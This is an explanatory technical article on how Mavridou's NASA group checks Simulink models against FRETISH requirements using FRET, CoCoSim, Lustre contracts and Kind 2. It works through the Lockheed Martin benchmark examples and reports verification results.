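# Anastasia Mavridou on checking Simulink models against FRET requirements

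## What Mavridou's group set out to connect, and the tools involved

Simulink is MathWorks' graphical language for control systems, in which engineers draw blocks, connect them with signals and run the diagram as a simulation. Anastasia Mavridou, a computer scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, and her colleagues have developed a way to automatically check Simulink models against requirements written in a restricted form of English. It uses two open-source NASA tools, FRET for the requirements and CoCoSim for the model. The work applies mainly to aerospace, where standards require developers to write requirements first and trace them to the code.

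The group starts from a mismatch between requirements and models. Requirements come early in a project, in ordinary English, and models come later, usually from other people who pick their own names for things. Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Simulink Model Analysis*, report from experience that the two are "hardly ever aligned". One of their examples comes from the Lockheed Martin challenge problems, ten public aerospace models that the company released with English requirements as a test for verification tools. An autopilot must latch a pull-up (command a climb and keep commanding it) when sensor readings pass their limits, provided that the pilot is not in control and the system is working. The English doesn't specify whether the pull-up must start at once or within some time limit, or whether the rule applies at every moment the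 conditions hold or only when they become true. Mavridou raises both questions about requirements from this set in a 2024 talk, *Let's speak FRETish*.

Translating the requirement sentence into logic fixes its meaning but doesn't link its names to the model. The requirement may use `sensorLimits` for a signal that the model calls `limits`, in a component called `fsm_12B`. In *Formalizing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*, Mavridou calls the names in a newly generated formula "meaningless when it comes to the model".

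Other tools already did parts of this work. *Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Model Analysis*, a longer account by Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, cites IBM's DOORS, which records English requirements and the links between them but gives them no formal meaning, and AGREE, which attaches formal contracts to an architecture model but doesn't help with the English requirements. Researchers had also checked formal properties against Simulink models before. A 2019 study by Shiva Nejati and colleagues relied on translation by hand, and a 2011 method by Balasubramanian and colleagues required each property to use the model's own variable names. In the poster paper, Mavridou and colleagues say their approach has neither restriction and can link results back to the requirement.

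### The people and the dates

Mavridou received her doctorate from EPFL in Lausanne in 2016, held a postdoctoral post at Vanderbilt University, and then joined the Robust Software Engineering group at Ames, according to the biography printed with her talk *Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Model Analysis*. Her employer is KBR, a NASA contractor, which is still her affiliation in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, December 2025).

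Mavridou first developed the link between FRET and CoCoSim with Hamza Bourbouh and Johann Schumann, both contractors at Ames at the time, Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Tom Pressburger of NASA, and Pierre-Loïc Garoche, then at the French aerospace laboratory Onera. Bourbouh (2019) gave an early public account in a talk, *Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Model Analysis*, at a Toulouse workshop on 20 June 2019. The poster paper followed in conference proceedings dated 24 March 2020. Later that year Mohammad Hejase joined the team for the full benchmark study, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020), *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*. Andreas Katis joined afterwards and presented FRET and CoCoSim at the December 2022 meeting of the Toulouse workshop (Katis 2022). He and Mavridou are now the contacts for FRET. Later case studies covered an inspection rover (2021), an aircraft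 with separate lift and cruise propulsion (2023) and a team of mapping rovers (2024).

### What each tool takes in and gives out

Three of the names below belong to languages, and it helps to keep them apart from the programs that read and write them.

| Name | What it is | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRET | requirements tool | sentences in FRETISH, its restricted English, and a list of the model's components and signals | explanations in words and diagrams, logical formulas, contracts |
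| Simulink | modelling language and simulator | blocks and signals | a model that runs |
| CoCoSim | add-on to Simulink | a model and its contracts | the model with monitors attached, and the same thing as Lustre code |
| Lustre | programming language | streams of input values, one value per time step | streams of output values |
| CoCoSpec | extension of Lustre | assumptions and guarantees | a contract for one component |
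| Kind 2 | model checker | Lustre code with properties to check | a proof, a counterexample or no answer |

A monitor is a block that reports at each step whether a requirement holds. A counterexample is a step-by-step record of a run of the model in which the requirement fails. Kind 2 searches for counterexamples using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold together. If Kind 2 finds a proof instead, the proof covers every run that the Lustre code allows, while simulations can cover only some of them.

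CoCoSim can also pass the model to Simulink Design Verifier, MathWorks' commercial checker. It also generates code, and coco-team, the group behind the original project, lists C and Rust as output languages as well as Lustre.

### A FRETISH sentence and its fields

The examples that Mavridou attaches to the separate fields of FRETISH fit together into one short requirement:

*In initialization mode, if x > 0 the Autopilot shall immediately satisfy autopilot_engaged.*

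"In initialization mode" is the scope, the part of the run when the requirement applies. "If x > 0" is the condition. "The Autopilot" names the component, and "shall" makes the sentence binding on it. "Immediately" is the timing, and "satisfy autopilot_engaged" is the response, which must be either true or false at each step.

A FRET requirement must include only a component, the word "shall" and a response. A requirement with no scope applies to the whole run, and one with no condition requires the response from the start of each interval that the scope defines.

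Newcomers are most likely to misread the condition. FRET treats "if x > 0" as a trigger, so the response is due at the step where x becomes positive, or at the first step of the scope if x is already positive. No further response is required while x stays positive. Many people would instead read the English as requiring a response at every step where x is positive. Mavridou and colleagues describe the 2025 version of the language, which adds the word "whenever" for a condition that applies at every step where it is true.

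A sentence's scope, condition and timing form its template key, which determines its formula. The sentence above has the key [in, regular, immediately], where "regular" is FRET's label for a triggering condition. In the benchmark study, Mavridou and colleagues counted 8 scopes, 2 kinds of condition and 7 timings, which give 112 keys. Timings added later raised the number to 160. "Whenever" conditions added 80 more, and a new field for probabilities added another 320, for a total of 560.

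### Past-time formulas

FRET writes each of these requirements in two logics, one that looks forward from the start of a run and one that looks back from its end. The route to Simulink uses the second, past-time metric linear temporal logic (pmLTL). Four operators do most of the work:

- `Y p` ("yesterday") is true if p held one step ago. `Y limits` means that the sensors were over their limits at the previous step.
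- `O p` ("once") is true if p holds now or held at some earlier step. `O pullup` means that the autopilot has pulled up at least once.
- `H p` ("historically") is true if p has held at every step so far. `H supported` means that support has never dropped out.
- `p S q` ("since") is true if q held at some step, possibly this one, and p has held at every step after it. `pullup S limits` means that the pull-up has stayed on ever since the limits signal was last true.

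On a run of six steps, with T for true and F for false, they come out like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `p` | T | T | F | T | T | F |
| `q` | F | F | F | T | F | F |
| `Y p` | F | T | T | F | T | T |
| `O q` | F | F | F | T | T | T |
| `H p` | T | T | F | F | F | F |
| `p S q` | F | F | F | T | T | F |

`H p` becomes false at step 2, when p first fails, and stays false even though p is true again at steps 3 and 4. This is how a safety requirement should behave. "Metric" refers to optional time bounds. For example, `O[0,3] p` is true if p is true now or was true at any of the last three steps.

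In its simplest reading, the autopilot requirement is "FSM shall always satisfy (limits & autopilot) => pullup", where FSM is the component and `autopilot` abbreviates the conditions about the pilot and the system. FRET translates this into `H((limits & autopilot) => pullup)`. The forward-looking version replaces `H` with `G` ("globally").

### Lustre, contracts and the reason for looking back

In Lustre, `pre p` is the value that p had one step earlier, and `p -> q` takes its first value from p and all later ones from q. The arrow is there largely to supply the first value that `pre` leaves undefined. Bourbouh shows both operators on small streams of numbers. If p is 11, 12, 13, 14, then `pre p` is undefined at the first step and continues 11, 12, 13. If q is 0, 2, 4, 6, then `p -> q` is 11, 2, 4, 6.

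With these an engineer can write "historically" in one line:

`Y = X -> (X and (pre Y))`

Here `Y` is the output stream, not the "yesterday" operator. At the first step, `Y` equals X. At each later step, `Y` is true if X holds and `Y` was true at the previous step. This requires storing only the previous value of `Y`, however long the run.

This route requires past-time formulas because a Lustre program computes each value from current inputs and stored values, and cannot read future values. CoCoSpec contracts are therefore pairs of past-time conditions, and the Lustre-based checkers in the chain accept requirements only in that form. The "always" requirements that make up most of the benchmark can be written this way without losing any meaning. Future-time formulas remain useful elsewhere, for instance with the model checker NuSMV.

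A contract separates what a component may rely on from what it owes in return. Bourbouh illustrates this with a stopwatch that has two buttons, `toggle` and `reset`:

- `assume not (toggle and reset)`: nobody presses both buttons at once.
- `guarantee time >= 0`: the displayed time is never negative.

Assumptions may mention only inputs, while guarantees may mention inputs and outputs. If A is the assumptions and G is the guarantees, a component satisfies its contract when `H A => G` holds at every step, meaning that the guarantees must hold whenever the assumptions have held up to that point. The first double press breaks the stopwatch's assumption, and the contract places no constraints on the stopwatch from then on, so a careless assumption can make a contract very easy to satisfy. Contracts can also contain modes, which pair a "require" with an "ensure". The stopwatch's resetting mode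 requires `reset` and ensures `time = 0`.

### The whole route

The papers number the stages slightly differently. In the order in which an engineer meets them, they are:

1. The engineer writes a requirement in FRETISH and compares FRET's explanation of it with what the English was supposed to mean, rewriting until the two agree.
2. FRET translates the sentence into a past-time formula.
3. CoCoSim extracts the names, types and positions of the model's components and signals, and the engineer ties each name in the requirement to one of them. This table is the architectural mapping. FRET fills it in by itself where the names happen to match.
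4. From the formula and the mapping, FRET generates a CoCoSpec contract and a file that records which requirement name belongs to which signal.
5. CoCoSim reads both files, builds a monitor out of ordinary Simulink blocks and attaches it at the right level of the model.
6. CoCoSim translates the model and its monitors into Lustre, and Kind 2 tries to prove each requirement or to break it.
7. If Kind 2 finds a counterexample, the engineer replays it in Simulink or in FRET and works out whether the model or the requirement is wrong.

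People are needed at the first, third and last steps, and software does the rest. This division matters because translation by hand is one source of errors, and Mavridou and colleagues describe their aim as keeping requirements and analysis fully aligned. Monitors are generated directly from the requirements. Results are reported in terms of both the requirements and the model, so the person who wrote a requirement can learn from a failure without being a Simulink specialist. The benchmark team had a practical reason to want this, since different members handled the requirements and the models.

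### The state of the software

NASA's *FRET* page on GitHub lists version 3.0 as the current release, under an Apache licence with a 2025 copyright. The release probably dates from spring 2025, because most files in tiacsys' *FRET*, a public copy that was up to date with NASA's repository, are dated between 27 March and 8 April of that year. Mavridou (anmavrid on GitHub) announced the version in *Announcing NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) v3.0!* and listed probabilistic requirements and automatic test generation as the main additions. The test generator uses Kind 2 for past-time formulas and NuSMV for future-time ones. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded a later change to the code on 10 June 2025.

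CoCoSim's current status is less certain. NASA's *Software V&V* page on GitHub still lists it as a public repository. That copy of the page must be later than June 2025, because it shows 458 stars for FRET and Ecosyste.ms recorded 357 that month. NASA's Software Engineering Handbook describes CoCoSim as under development, but the entry is undated and links to the project's original repository, which coco-team now labels deprecated. CoCoSim's installation guide names MATLAB R2017b as the well-tested version and advises against the packaged releases because they clash with too many machine configurations. Anyone who wants to repeat the route today can get the code, but will probably have to build it from source and may well need an old copy of MATLAB.

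## From an English requirement to a contract on the Simulink model

One of the benchmark models is an autopilot for the de Havilland Beaver, a single-engined propeller aircraft. In roll hold mode, the autopilot steers towards a fixed roll angle, called the roll hold reference. Requirement AP-003c states that if the roll angle is above 30 degrees when the pilot engages the mode, the autopilot must set the reference to 30 degrees in the same direction. For example, an aircraft banked 50 degrees to the left should get a reference of 30 degrees left.

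Mavridou and colleagues take this requirement through the whole route in their benchmark study. They needed three attempts to write it in FRETISH.

### Three versions of one sentence

The team began by picking out the variables in the English and turning its parts into expressions, which the study abbreviates to single letters:

- `p` is `abs(roll_angle) > 30`, a bank of more than 30 degrees to either side.
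- `q` is `roll_hold_mode_engagement`.
- `r` is `roll_hold_reference = 30 * sign(roll_angle)`, where `sign` gives 1 or -1 depending on the direction.

Version 1 followed the English closely: *If p & q Autopilot shall immediately satisfy r.*

FRET's written explanation and diagram showed that the condition was a trigger. The team then tried the sentence in FRET's simulator, where a user sets each variable to true or false at each step and a coloured row shows whether the requirement holds. They made `p` and `q` true for two consecutive steps and `r` true only at the first. The row stayed green, meaning the requirement held, but the team wanted the response at every step where the condition was true.

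Version 2 moved the condition into the response: *Autopilot shall always satisfy (p & q) => r.* The row turned red on the same run.

The name `roll_hold_mode_engagement` was still ambiguous. Mavridou and colleagues ask "What does that mean?" next to it in their conference slides. It could refer to the moment the mode comes on or the whole time it is on. Version 3 removes the name and makes roll hold the scope: *When in roll_hold mode Autopilot shall immediately satisfy p => r.* With this scope, "immediately" means the first step of each period in the mode.

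A made-up run shows how much the name matters. In this run, `q` has the broader meaning, so it is true whenever the mode is on.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `roll_hold` (and `q`) | F | T | T | T | F | T | T |
| `p` | F | F | T | T | T | T | T |
| Version 1 requires `r` | | | yes | | | yes | |
| Version 2 requires `r` | | | yes | yes | | yes | yes |
| Version 3 requires `r` | | | | | | yes | |

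The pilot engages the mode at steps 1 and 5, and the bank is steep only at the second engagement, so version 3 matches the English. If `q` were true only at the step where the mode comes on, all three versions would require `r` only at step 5. Versions 1 and 2 therefore depended on that definition of `q`, which nobody had written down.

For the same requirement, the formula in the 2019 study by Nejati and colleagues requires a reference of 30 at every step where the roll angle is above 30. Mavridou and colleagues object that this omits the time of engagement. The formula also doesn't cover banks to the left, where the angle is negative.

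Combining "if" with "always" can lead to a similar mistake. Pressburger (2022), in *FRET Tutorial*, starts from an English requirement that an autopilot maintain altitude whenever the pilot has selected altitude hold. The obvious FRETISH sentence is "if altitude_hold_selected the altitude_hold_autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude". But "always" after a trigger means from then on, so the autopilot would have to maintain altitude for the rest of the run, even after the pilot deselected altitude hold. Pressburger's second attempt moves the condition into the response, as the team did with AP-003c.

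Mavridou and colleagues report that they relied heavily on the explanations and the simulator throughout the benchmark. Because they developed the tool, their experience shows that even people who know the language well misjudge sentences in it. It doesn't show how well a newcomer would do.

### The formula

Version 3 has the template key [in, null, immediately], where "null" means that there is no condition. FRET takes the formula stored for that key and fills in the names:

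`H((roll_hold & (FTP | Y !roll_hold)) => (p => r))`

`FTP` ("first time point") is true at the first step of a run and false afterwards. `roll_hold & Y !roll_hold` is true at the moment of engagement, when the mode is on and was off one step earlier. If a run begins with the mode already on, there is no earlier step, so `Y !roll_hold` is false and the formula needs `FTP` to cover this case.

`FTP` is misprinted as `!FTP` in the study's running text and in the slides. The study's list of templates and its generated code both have the correct `FTP`. With `!FTP`, the requirement would apply at every step in roll hold mode except the first step of the run.

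This formula is short enough to write by hand, but others aren't. The one for [in, regular, always], which two of the autopilot's other requirements use, fills more than a dozen lines of nested operators in the study.

### The architectural mapping

The engineer now has to match the formula's three names to the components and ports that CoCoSim has extracted from the model. CoCoSim lists each port's name, data type and dimensions, and whether it is an input or an output. If FRET can't match a name by itself, the engineer picks a component or port from a drop-down menu, and FRET fills in the type and dimensions from CoCoSim's list.

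For AP-003c the result is:

| Name in the requirement | Signal in the model |
|---|---|
| `roll_angle` | `Phi` |
| `roll_hold_reference` | `PhiRef_cmd` |
| `roll_hold` | `RollHold` |

All three signals belong to the Roll Autopilot component inside Autopilot, and the mapping stores the full path to each. Only `roll_hold` resembles its counterpart, though the match isn't exact.

Such mismatches are normal when different people write the requirements and the model. If the requirements come first, their writers have no model names to copy. The mapping requires knowing, for example, that `Phi` is the roll angle. In the benchmark, the requirements expert and a control engineer did it together. If an engineer picks the wrong signal but its type fits, FRET cannot detect the error, and the checker will analyse a different requirement from the one written.

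Some names in a requirement have no corresponding signal in the Simulink model. An engineer can declare such a name as an internal variable and define it with a Lustre expression. For example, `autopilot` in the pull-up requirement is defined as `supported and not apfail and not standby`.

FRET exports a component only when this information is complete. In *Variable mapping*, a post on the project's forum, the user anaisac asked why only two components could be exported to CoCoSim, and noted that only those two had a mapping. Andreas Katis replied that a complete variable has a role (input, output or internal) and a data type, and that an internal variable also needs a Lustre expression. FRET accepts only part of the Lustre language for these expressions.

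### From operators to Lustre code

The guarantee that FRET generates for AP-003c looks almost the same as the formula. With `p` and `r` again standing for the full expressions, it is:

`guarantee H((roll_hold and (FTP or (pre (not roll_hold)))) => p => r)`

`Y` has become `pre`, and the missing first value of `pre` does no harm because `FTP` is already true at that step.

The `H` here calls a small Lustre program, or node, from a library that the team wrote with one node for each past-time operator. The translation can therefore keep the structure of the formula and replace each operator with a call. Besides "historically", which the previous section showed, the library has these untimed operators:

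- Once X: `Y = X or (false -> pre Y)`
- Y since X: `Z = X or (Y and (false -> pre Z))`
- Y since inclusive X: `Z = Y and (X or (false -> pre Z))`, which also needs Y to hold at the step where X does

Operators with time bounds need to count. The node for "once within the last N steps" keeps a counter C:

`C = if X then 0 else (-1 -> pre C + (if pre C < 0 then 0 else 1))`

`Y = 0 <= C and C <= N`

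C is the number of steps since X was last true. It starts at -1 and stays there until X is true for the first time. At that point it becomes 0, and it then goes up by one at each step until X is true again. The output is true when C lies between 0 and N. For N = 2:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | F | T | F | F | F | T | F | F |
| C | -1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
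| Output | F | T | T | T | F | T | T | T |

At step 0 nothing has happened yet, and the -1 keeps the output false. At step 4, X was last true three steps ago, which is too long. The node stores one integer, however large N is.

If the interval ends before the present step, the general node `OT` first delays X and then uses the same counter. For "between one and three steps ago", it delays X by one step and sets N to 2. The timed version of "historically" needs no counter of its own, since p has held throughout an interval exactly when "not p" never occurred in it.

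One of the benchmark's neural network requirements has the timing "for 200 sec" in its FRETISH sentence. FRET used a timed operator to translate this as `OT(200,0,FTP)`, which means that the run began at most 200 steps ago. The code counts steps, so it matches the sentence only if the model takes one step per second. The counterexample for AP-003c has steps of 0.025 seconds, and at that rate 200 seconds would be 8,000 steps.

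### Testing the translation

A mistake in the library would affect every requirement that used the faulty operator, so the team tested the generated code automatically. Their set-up extended one that FRET already had for its formulas, and it worked as follows:

1. A generator produced short example runs. It built some around boundary cases, such as a response exactly at a deadline, and generated 60,000 others at random over steps 0 to 12.
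2. For each run and template key, a program called the oracle worked out from the definition of FRETISH whether the requirement should hold.
3. Kind 2 ran the generated code on the same values. It worked as an interpreter here, computing the result for one given run instead of searching for a proof.
4. The team's software compared Kind 2's result at the last step with the oracle's answer.

The tests found an error in `OT` when they checked the template for a response due within a given time, with no scope and no condition. In the failing run, the limit was 2 and the response first occurred at step 2, which is just in time because steps 0, 1 and 2 all count. The oracle returned "true", but Kind 2 returned "false".

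The generated code required the start of the run to be at most one step back while no response had occurred. This allows the response to be missing at steps 0 and 1 but not at step 2. The team's first definition of `OT` left out the far end of its interval, so the code reported a violation one step too early, at step 1. Writing `C < N` instead of `C <= N` in the counter above would have the same effect, wrongly making the outputs at steps 3 and 7 false.

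Mavridou and colleagues remark that they made this mistake despite knowing the operators well, which is a good reason to generate and test such code instead of writing it again for each project. The tests don't prove the code correct, since they cover runs of at most 13 steps and an error in how the oracle interprets FRETISH could go undetected. They also start from the template key, so they can't catch a sentence like version 1 of AP-003c, which FRET translated faithfully but which meant the wrong thing.

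### Attaching the monitor

FRET now writes the contract and a JSON file that lists the full path of the Simulink signal each name refers to.

Mavridou and colleagues describe how CoCoSim turns these files into blocks. A separate compiler, LustreC, analyzes the structure of the Lustre code. CoCoSim then builds each node as a Simulink subsystem and places a copy wherever the code calls that node. It translates `pre` into a Unit Delay block, which outputs its input from the previous step. It translates "and", "or" and the comparisons into the corresponding standard blocks. The blocks for "assume" and "guarantee" come from a library included with CoCoSim.

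Finally, CoCoSim uses the path file to find the right component and connect the signals. The AP-003c monitor reads `Phi`, `RollHold` and `PhiRef_cmd` inside Roll Autopilot but doesn't alter them, so the autopilot behaves as it did before. The engineer can simulate the model with the monitor attached or pass both to Kind 2, which found a run that violates version 3.

### Choosing an export

The contract and path file suit a project that has a Simulink model. If the component is a Lustre program, the engineer can export the requirements as Lustre and give them to Kind 2 directly. The contract language is the same in both cases, but without CoCoSim the engineer has to attach the contract. The *Lustre Input* page of Kind 2's documentation describes how to import the contract with a special comment between the node's header and its body. In Bourbouh's stopwatch example, this one-line comment also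 matches the contract's `time` to the program's `count`, so it serves as the architectural mapping.

Projects that use neither language can still work from the formulas. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) calls this "FRET-Guided" verification. If another tool accepts temporal logic, the engineer can give it the formula unchanged. Otherwise, the engineer rewrites the property by hand in the tool's own language, using the formula and the FRETISH sentence as a guide. Mavridou's group wanted to avoid this kind of manual translation.

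Some exported files have needed repairs before they worked. In *Fret to Simulink A/G Contract*, StefanoCentomo reported on the forum that LustreC rejected a contract from FRET 2.6 for a single requirement on airspeed. Katis traced the failure to the contract having no inputs, since airspeed was an output, and suggested adding an input. A later file from the same user defined `FTP` but referred to it as `__FTP`, and LustreC also failed to read `5-1` without spaces around the minus sign. Katis wrote that fixes were coming. All three problems stopped the compiler, so they delayed the user but couldn't produce a wrong verdict.

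### What FRETISH couldn't express, and what changed

The team formalized 69 of the 74 benchmark requirements. Only one of the other five was left out because FRET's language couldn't express it. Of the rest, one was outside the scope of its model, one was trivial, and two were too unclear to interpret even with the control engineer's help.

FRETISH couldn't express one requirement, TUI-004, which describes a component that integrates a signal over time. If the input stays at 1.0 for ten seconds, the output should be 10, give or take 0.1. In 2020, a FRETISH condition could only describe a trigger at one moment, not a state that had to persist.

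Several other requirements needed the previous value of a variable. The revised AP-003c, for instance, refers to the roll angle one step earlier. Lustre has `pre` for this and Simulink has delay blocks, but FRETISH had no equivalent, so the team defined internal variables in the contract. These requirements are counted among the 69, but the English sentence doesn't contain their full meaning, much as with `roll_hold_mode_engagement`.

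The team also had no convenient way to make one statement about every element of a matrix. Requirement EUL-001 defines a 3-by-3 matrix as the product of two others, so the team had to split it into nine requirements, one for each element.

Later versions of the language removed several of these limits. By May 2022, Pressburger's tutorial listed `preBool`, `preInt` and `preReal`, which give the previous value of an expression and take a starting value for the first step. It also listed `persisted(n,p)` for a condition that has lasted n steps. Ten seconds at TUI-004's rate of 10 steps per second is 100 steps, so an engineer could write its condition as something like `persisted(100, xin = 1.0)`. The language also gained the timing "at the next timepoint", which can be used, for example, to require a circuit breaker to shut off one step after an overload begins. The 2025 version that Mavridou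 and colleagues describe added "whenever". With it, version 2 of AP-003c becomes *Whenever p & q Autopilot shall immediately satisfy r*, which is close to how most people would have read version 1.

The new timings and conditions, together with the field for probabilities, raised the number of template keys from 112 in 2020 to 160 by 2022 and 560 in 2025. These totals are a poor guide to how much of the language a project will use. The benchmark needed only 7 of the 112 keys available at the time, and 75% of its formalizations used the simplest, [null, null, always]. The new expressions for previous values and persistence don't add to the count because they go inside a condition or response and leave the key unchanged.

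One remaining limit is that the expressions in the 2022 tutorials by Pressburger and by Mavridou, in *Capturing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*, include no quantifier such as "for every". *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025), a study by outside researchers, lists other limits: complex dependencies on past events, event counting, structural constraints and optimization requirements. It also includes the variable mapping and the need to know several tools among the route's remaining manual burdens. The lack of event counting is the easiest gap to work around because Lustre can count, as the node for "once within the last N steps" shows. An engineer can define the count as an internal variable and use its name in the requirement, but readers will then need the Lustre code to know exactly what it counts.

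## Checking the model with Kind 2 and finding what is at fault

Once CoCoSim has translated the model and its monitors into Lustre, Kind 2 checks whether any run makes a monitor false. It can't try every run, because runs can go on forever and inputs can take infinitely many values.

### How Kind 2 reaches a verdict

The documentation of Kind 2 (2026), version 3.0.0, describes several processes that search for violations and proofs in parallel. One uses an SMT solver to check whether any run of a given length breaks the property, then tries longer runs. Others try to prove the property by k-induction or by IC3, also known as PDR.

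A small counter from the documentation shows the difference. It starts at 0, goes up by 1 at each step and returns to 0 after 3. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that it never equals 5.

Ordinary induction requires that the property holds at the start and that every step from a state where it holds leads to another such state. The second condition fails here because 4 satisfies the property but the next value, 5, violates it. The real counter never reaches 4, but induction covers every state that satisfies the property, including unreachable ones. k-induction assumes that the property holds for k steps in a row. With k = 2, a violation would need two consecutive values before the 5, and the second would have to be 4. No value leads to 4, since the counter goes from 3 to 0. Neither of the first two values of a real run is 5, so the proof covers runs of any length.

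k-induction cannot prove that the counter never equals -1, however large k is, because the sequence -4, -3, -2, -1 obeys the counter's rule and extends backwards without end. IC3 handles such cases by strengthening the property until ordinary induction works. Here, "the counter is never negative" would be enough. Champion, Mebsout and colleagues (2016), in *The KIND 2 Model Checker*, found the methods complementary, since k-induction proves some properties that IC3 has trouble strengthening.

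The possible verdicts are:

- Valid: Kind 2 has a proof for every run of the Lustre program that respects the contract's assumptions. It can write the proof out as a certificate for a separate program to check. The certificate starts from the Lustre code, so it doesn't cover CoCoSim's translation from Simulink.
- Invalid, or "falsifiable" in Kind 2's output: Kind 2 has a counterexample.
- Undecided, or "unknown": Kind 2 found neither. It may report how many steps it has checked without a violation, but later steps remain open.

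### When the model departs from the requirement

For version 3 of AP-003c, the roll hold requirement, Kind 2 returned "invalid" and this counterexample, which Mavridou and colleagues print in the benchmark study:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| `roll_angle` | 0 | -90 |
| `roll_hold` | F | T |
| `roll_hold_reference` | 3 | 0 |

The pilot engages roll hold with the aircraft banked 90 degrees to the left, so the reference should be -30, but it is 0, the roll angle one step earlier.

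The run includes a roll of 90 degrees in a fortieth of a second, which no aircraft can do. Kind 2 allowed it because it analysed the Roll Autopilot component by itself, where the roll angle is an input that can take any value at any step. Although an engineer might dismiss the run as unrealistic, the team looked at the blocks and found that the model stores the roll angle from just before engagement and holds it while the mode is on. They rewrote the response in version 4 as `(abs(roll_angle) > 30) => roll_hold_reference = previous(roll_angle)`, and Kind 2 proved that version.

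Version 4 describes what the model does and omits the 30-degree limit. In a steady 50-degree bank, it requires a reference of 50 degrees, while the English requirement specifies 30. Since Kind 2 proved version 4, the model must give 50, so the fault is more than a one-step delay. Mavridou and colleagues believe the model is incomplete or wrong, and their results still count AP-003c as invalid. If a project kept only version 4 and its verdict, it would have a proved requirement that allows behavior the original prohibits.

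The team revised the pull-up requirement, FSM-001, in a similar way. Kind 2 found a counterexample to the simplest version, so they allowed a delay of one step. Kind 2 then found a run in which the autopilot pulled up the first time the sensors exceeded their limits but not the second time. Mavridou and colleagues simulated this run and worked out that the model starts a pull-up only if the limits signal was true at the previous step and had been false for at least three steps before that. They narrowed the requirement to match, and Kind 2 proved it. A flight control expert would still have to judge whether an autopilot may ignore a second warning that comes so soon, because the proof doesn't settle that.

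### When the requirements conflict

The same autopilot model has a state called TRANSITION. FSM-002 requires the model to move from TRANSITION to STANDBY when the pilot is in control. FSM-003 requires it to move from TRANSITION to NOMINAL when the system is supported and the sensor data is good. Kind 2 proved FSM-002 and found a one-step counterexample to FSM-003, in which all three conditions are true and the model goes to STANDBY. No model could satisfy both requirements on that input. The team added "the pilot is not in control" to the condition of FSM-003, and Kind 2 proved the revised requirement. The change sensibly gives the pilot priority, but neither English requirement states that priority.

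Adding a condition was one of two probes that the team used after an "invalid". Most of their requirements had the form "always, A implies B". The probes were:

1. Strengthen A and check again. If the narrower requirement is valid, the failures all lie in the cases that the new condition excludes.
2. Ask Kind 2 to prove that B is always false. A counterexample is then a run in which B does occur, and its inputs suggest what A is missing. A proof would mean that the model can never produce the response.

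Kind 2 can now do part of this work by generating missing assumptions on request. Its documentation gives the example of a component that must output `e1` when signal `s1` is on and `e2` when `s2` is on. Both requirements fail if both signals are on, just as FSM-003 failed when the pilot was in control. Kind 2 generates the assumption that the signals are never on together unless `e1` equals `e2`. These assumptions concern a single step, so the feature couldn't have found the three-step gap in FSM-001.

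The conflict between FSM-002 and FSM-003 is visible without a model. *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Mavridou, Katis and colleagues, 2021) describes how FRET looks for such conflicts by checking realizability. A set of requirements is realizable if some system could satisfy all of them whatever its inputs. Consistency is weaker because it requires only that some run satisfies them all. FSM-002 and FSM-003 are consistent, because a run in which the pilot never takes control can satisfy both. However, they are unrealizable, because the pilot may take control while the system is supported and the data is good.

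Some conflicts involve several steps. In *Requirements elicitation, analysis and verification using FRET and CoCoSim*, Katis gives an example of two requirements that apply when the autopilot is in a state called MANEUVER. One requires it to go to STANDBY and stay there for the next five steps, while the other requires it to reach TRANSITION within five steps. The conditions for both can hold at once, and then no sequence of states satisfies both requirements. FRET reports the smallest sets of requirements that conflict and can simulate them. It also reduces the work by splitting a large set into groups that don't affect each other and checking each group separately. Katis compared six requirements tools and found that only FRET did this splitting, but two of the others could handle requirements that something must eventually happen, which FRET's check couldn't.

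Engineers can run this check as soon as they know the type of each variable and whether it is an input or an output. *Plenty to FRET About*, a November 2026 paper on requirements for robots that help people dress, lists the check among FRET's functions. This check can't replace checking the model, though. The benchmark model doesn't satisfy AP-003c, even though it is easy to imagine a system that does.

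### When the proof is empty

"A implies B" is true whenever A is false. If A can never become true in the model, Kind 2 returns "valid" whatever B is. In the Beaver autopilot, Mavridou and colleagues found a mode that the model never enters, so any requirement limited to that mode was valid regardless of what it required.

A mistake in an assumption can have the same effect. In the Kind 2 documentation's version of the stopwatch, someone writes "or" instead of "and" in the assumption that nobody presses both buttons at once, so the contract assumes that nobody presses either button. The stopwatch never starts, so everything the contract requires of a running stopwatch is trivially true.

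Kind 2 now checks by default that each mode in a contract is reachable. It also checks that the condition is reachable in a property written with the keyword `provided`, which separates the condition from the response. It does not do this for an ordinary guarantee of the form "A implies B", the most common form in the benchmark, so the engineer has to check separately whether A can occur.

### Results on the ten models

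The team ran Kind 2 version 1.1.0 on a laptop with a two-hour limit. Mavridou and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Requirements | Formalized | Analysed | Valid | Invalid | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplex signal monitor (TSM) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Autopilot state machine (FSM) | 13 | 13 | 13 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Tustin integrator (TUI) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Control loop regulators (REG) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
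| Nonlinear guidance (NLG) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Neural network (NN) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Effector blender (EB) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Beaver autopilot (AP) | 14 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Airspeed monitor (SWIM) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Euler transformation (EUL) | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
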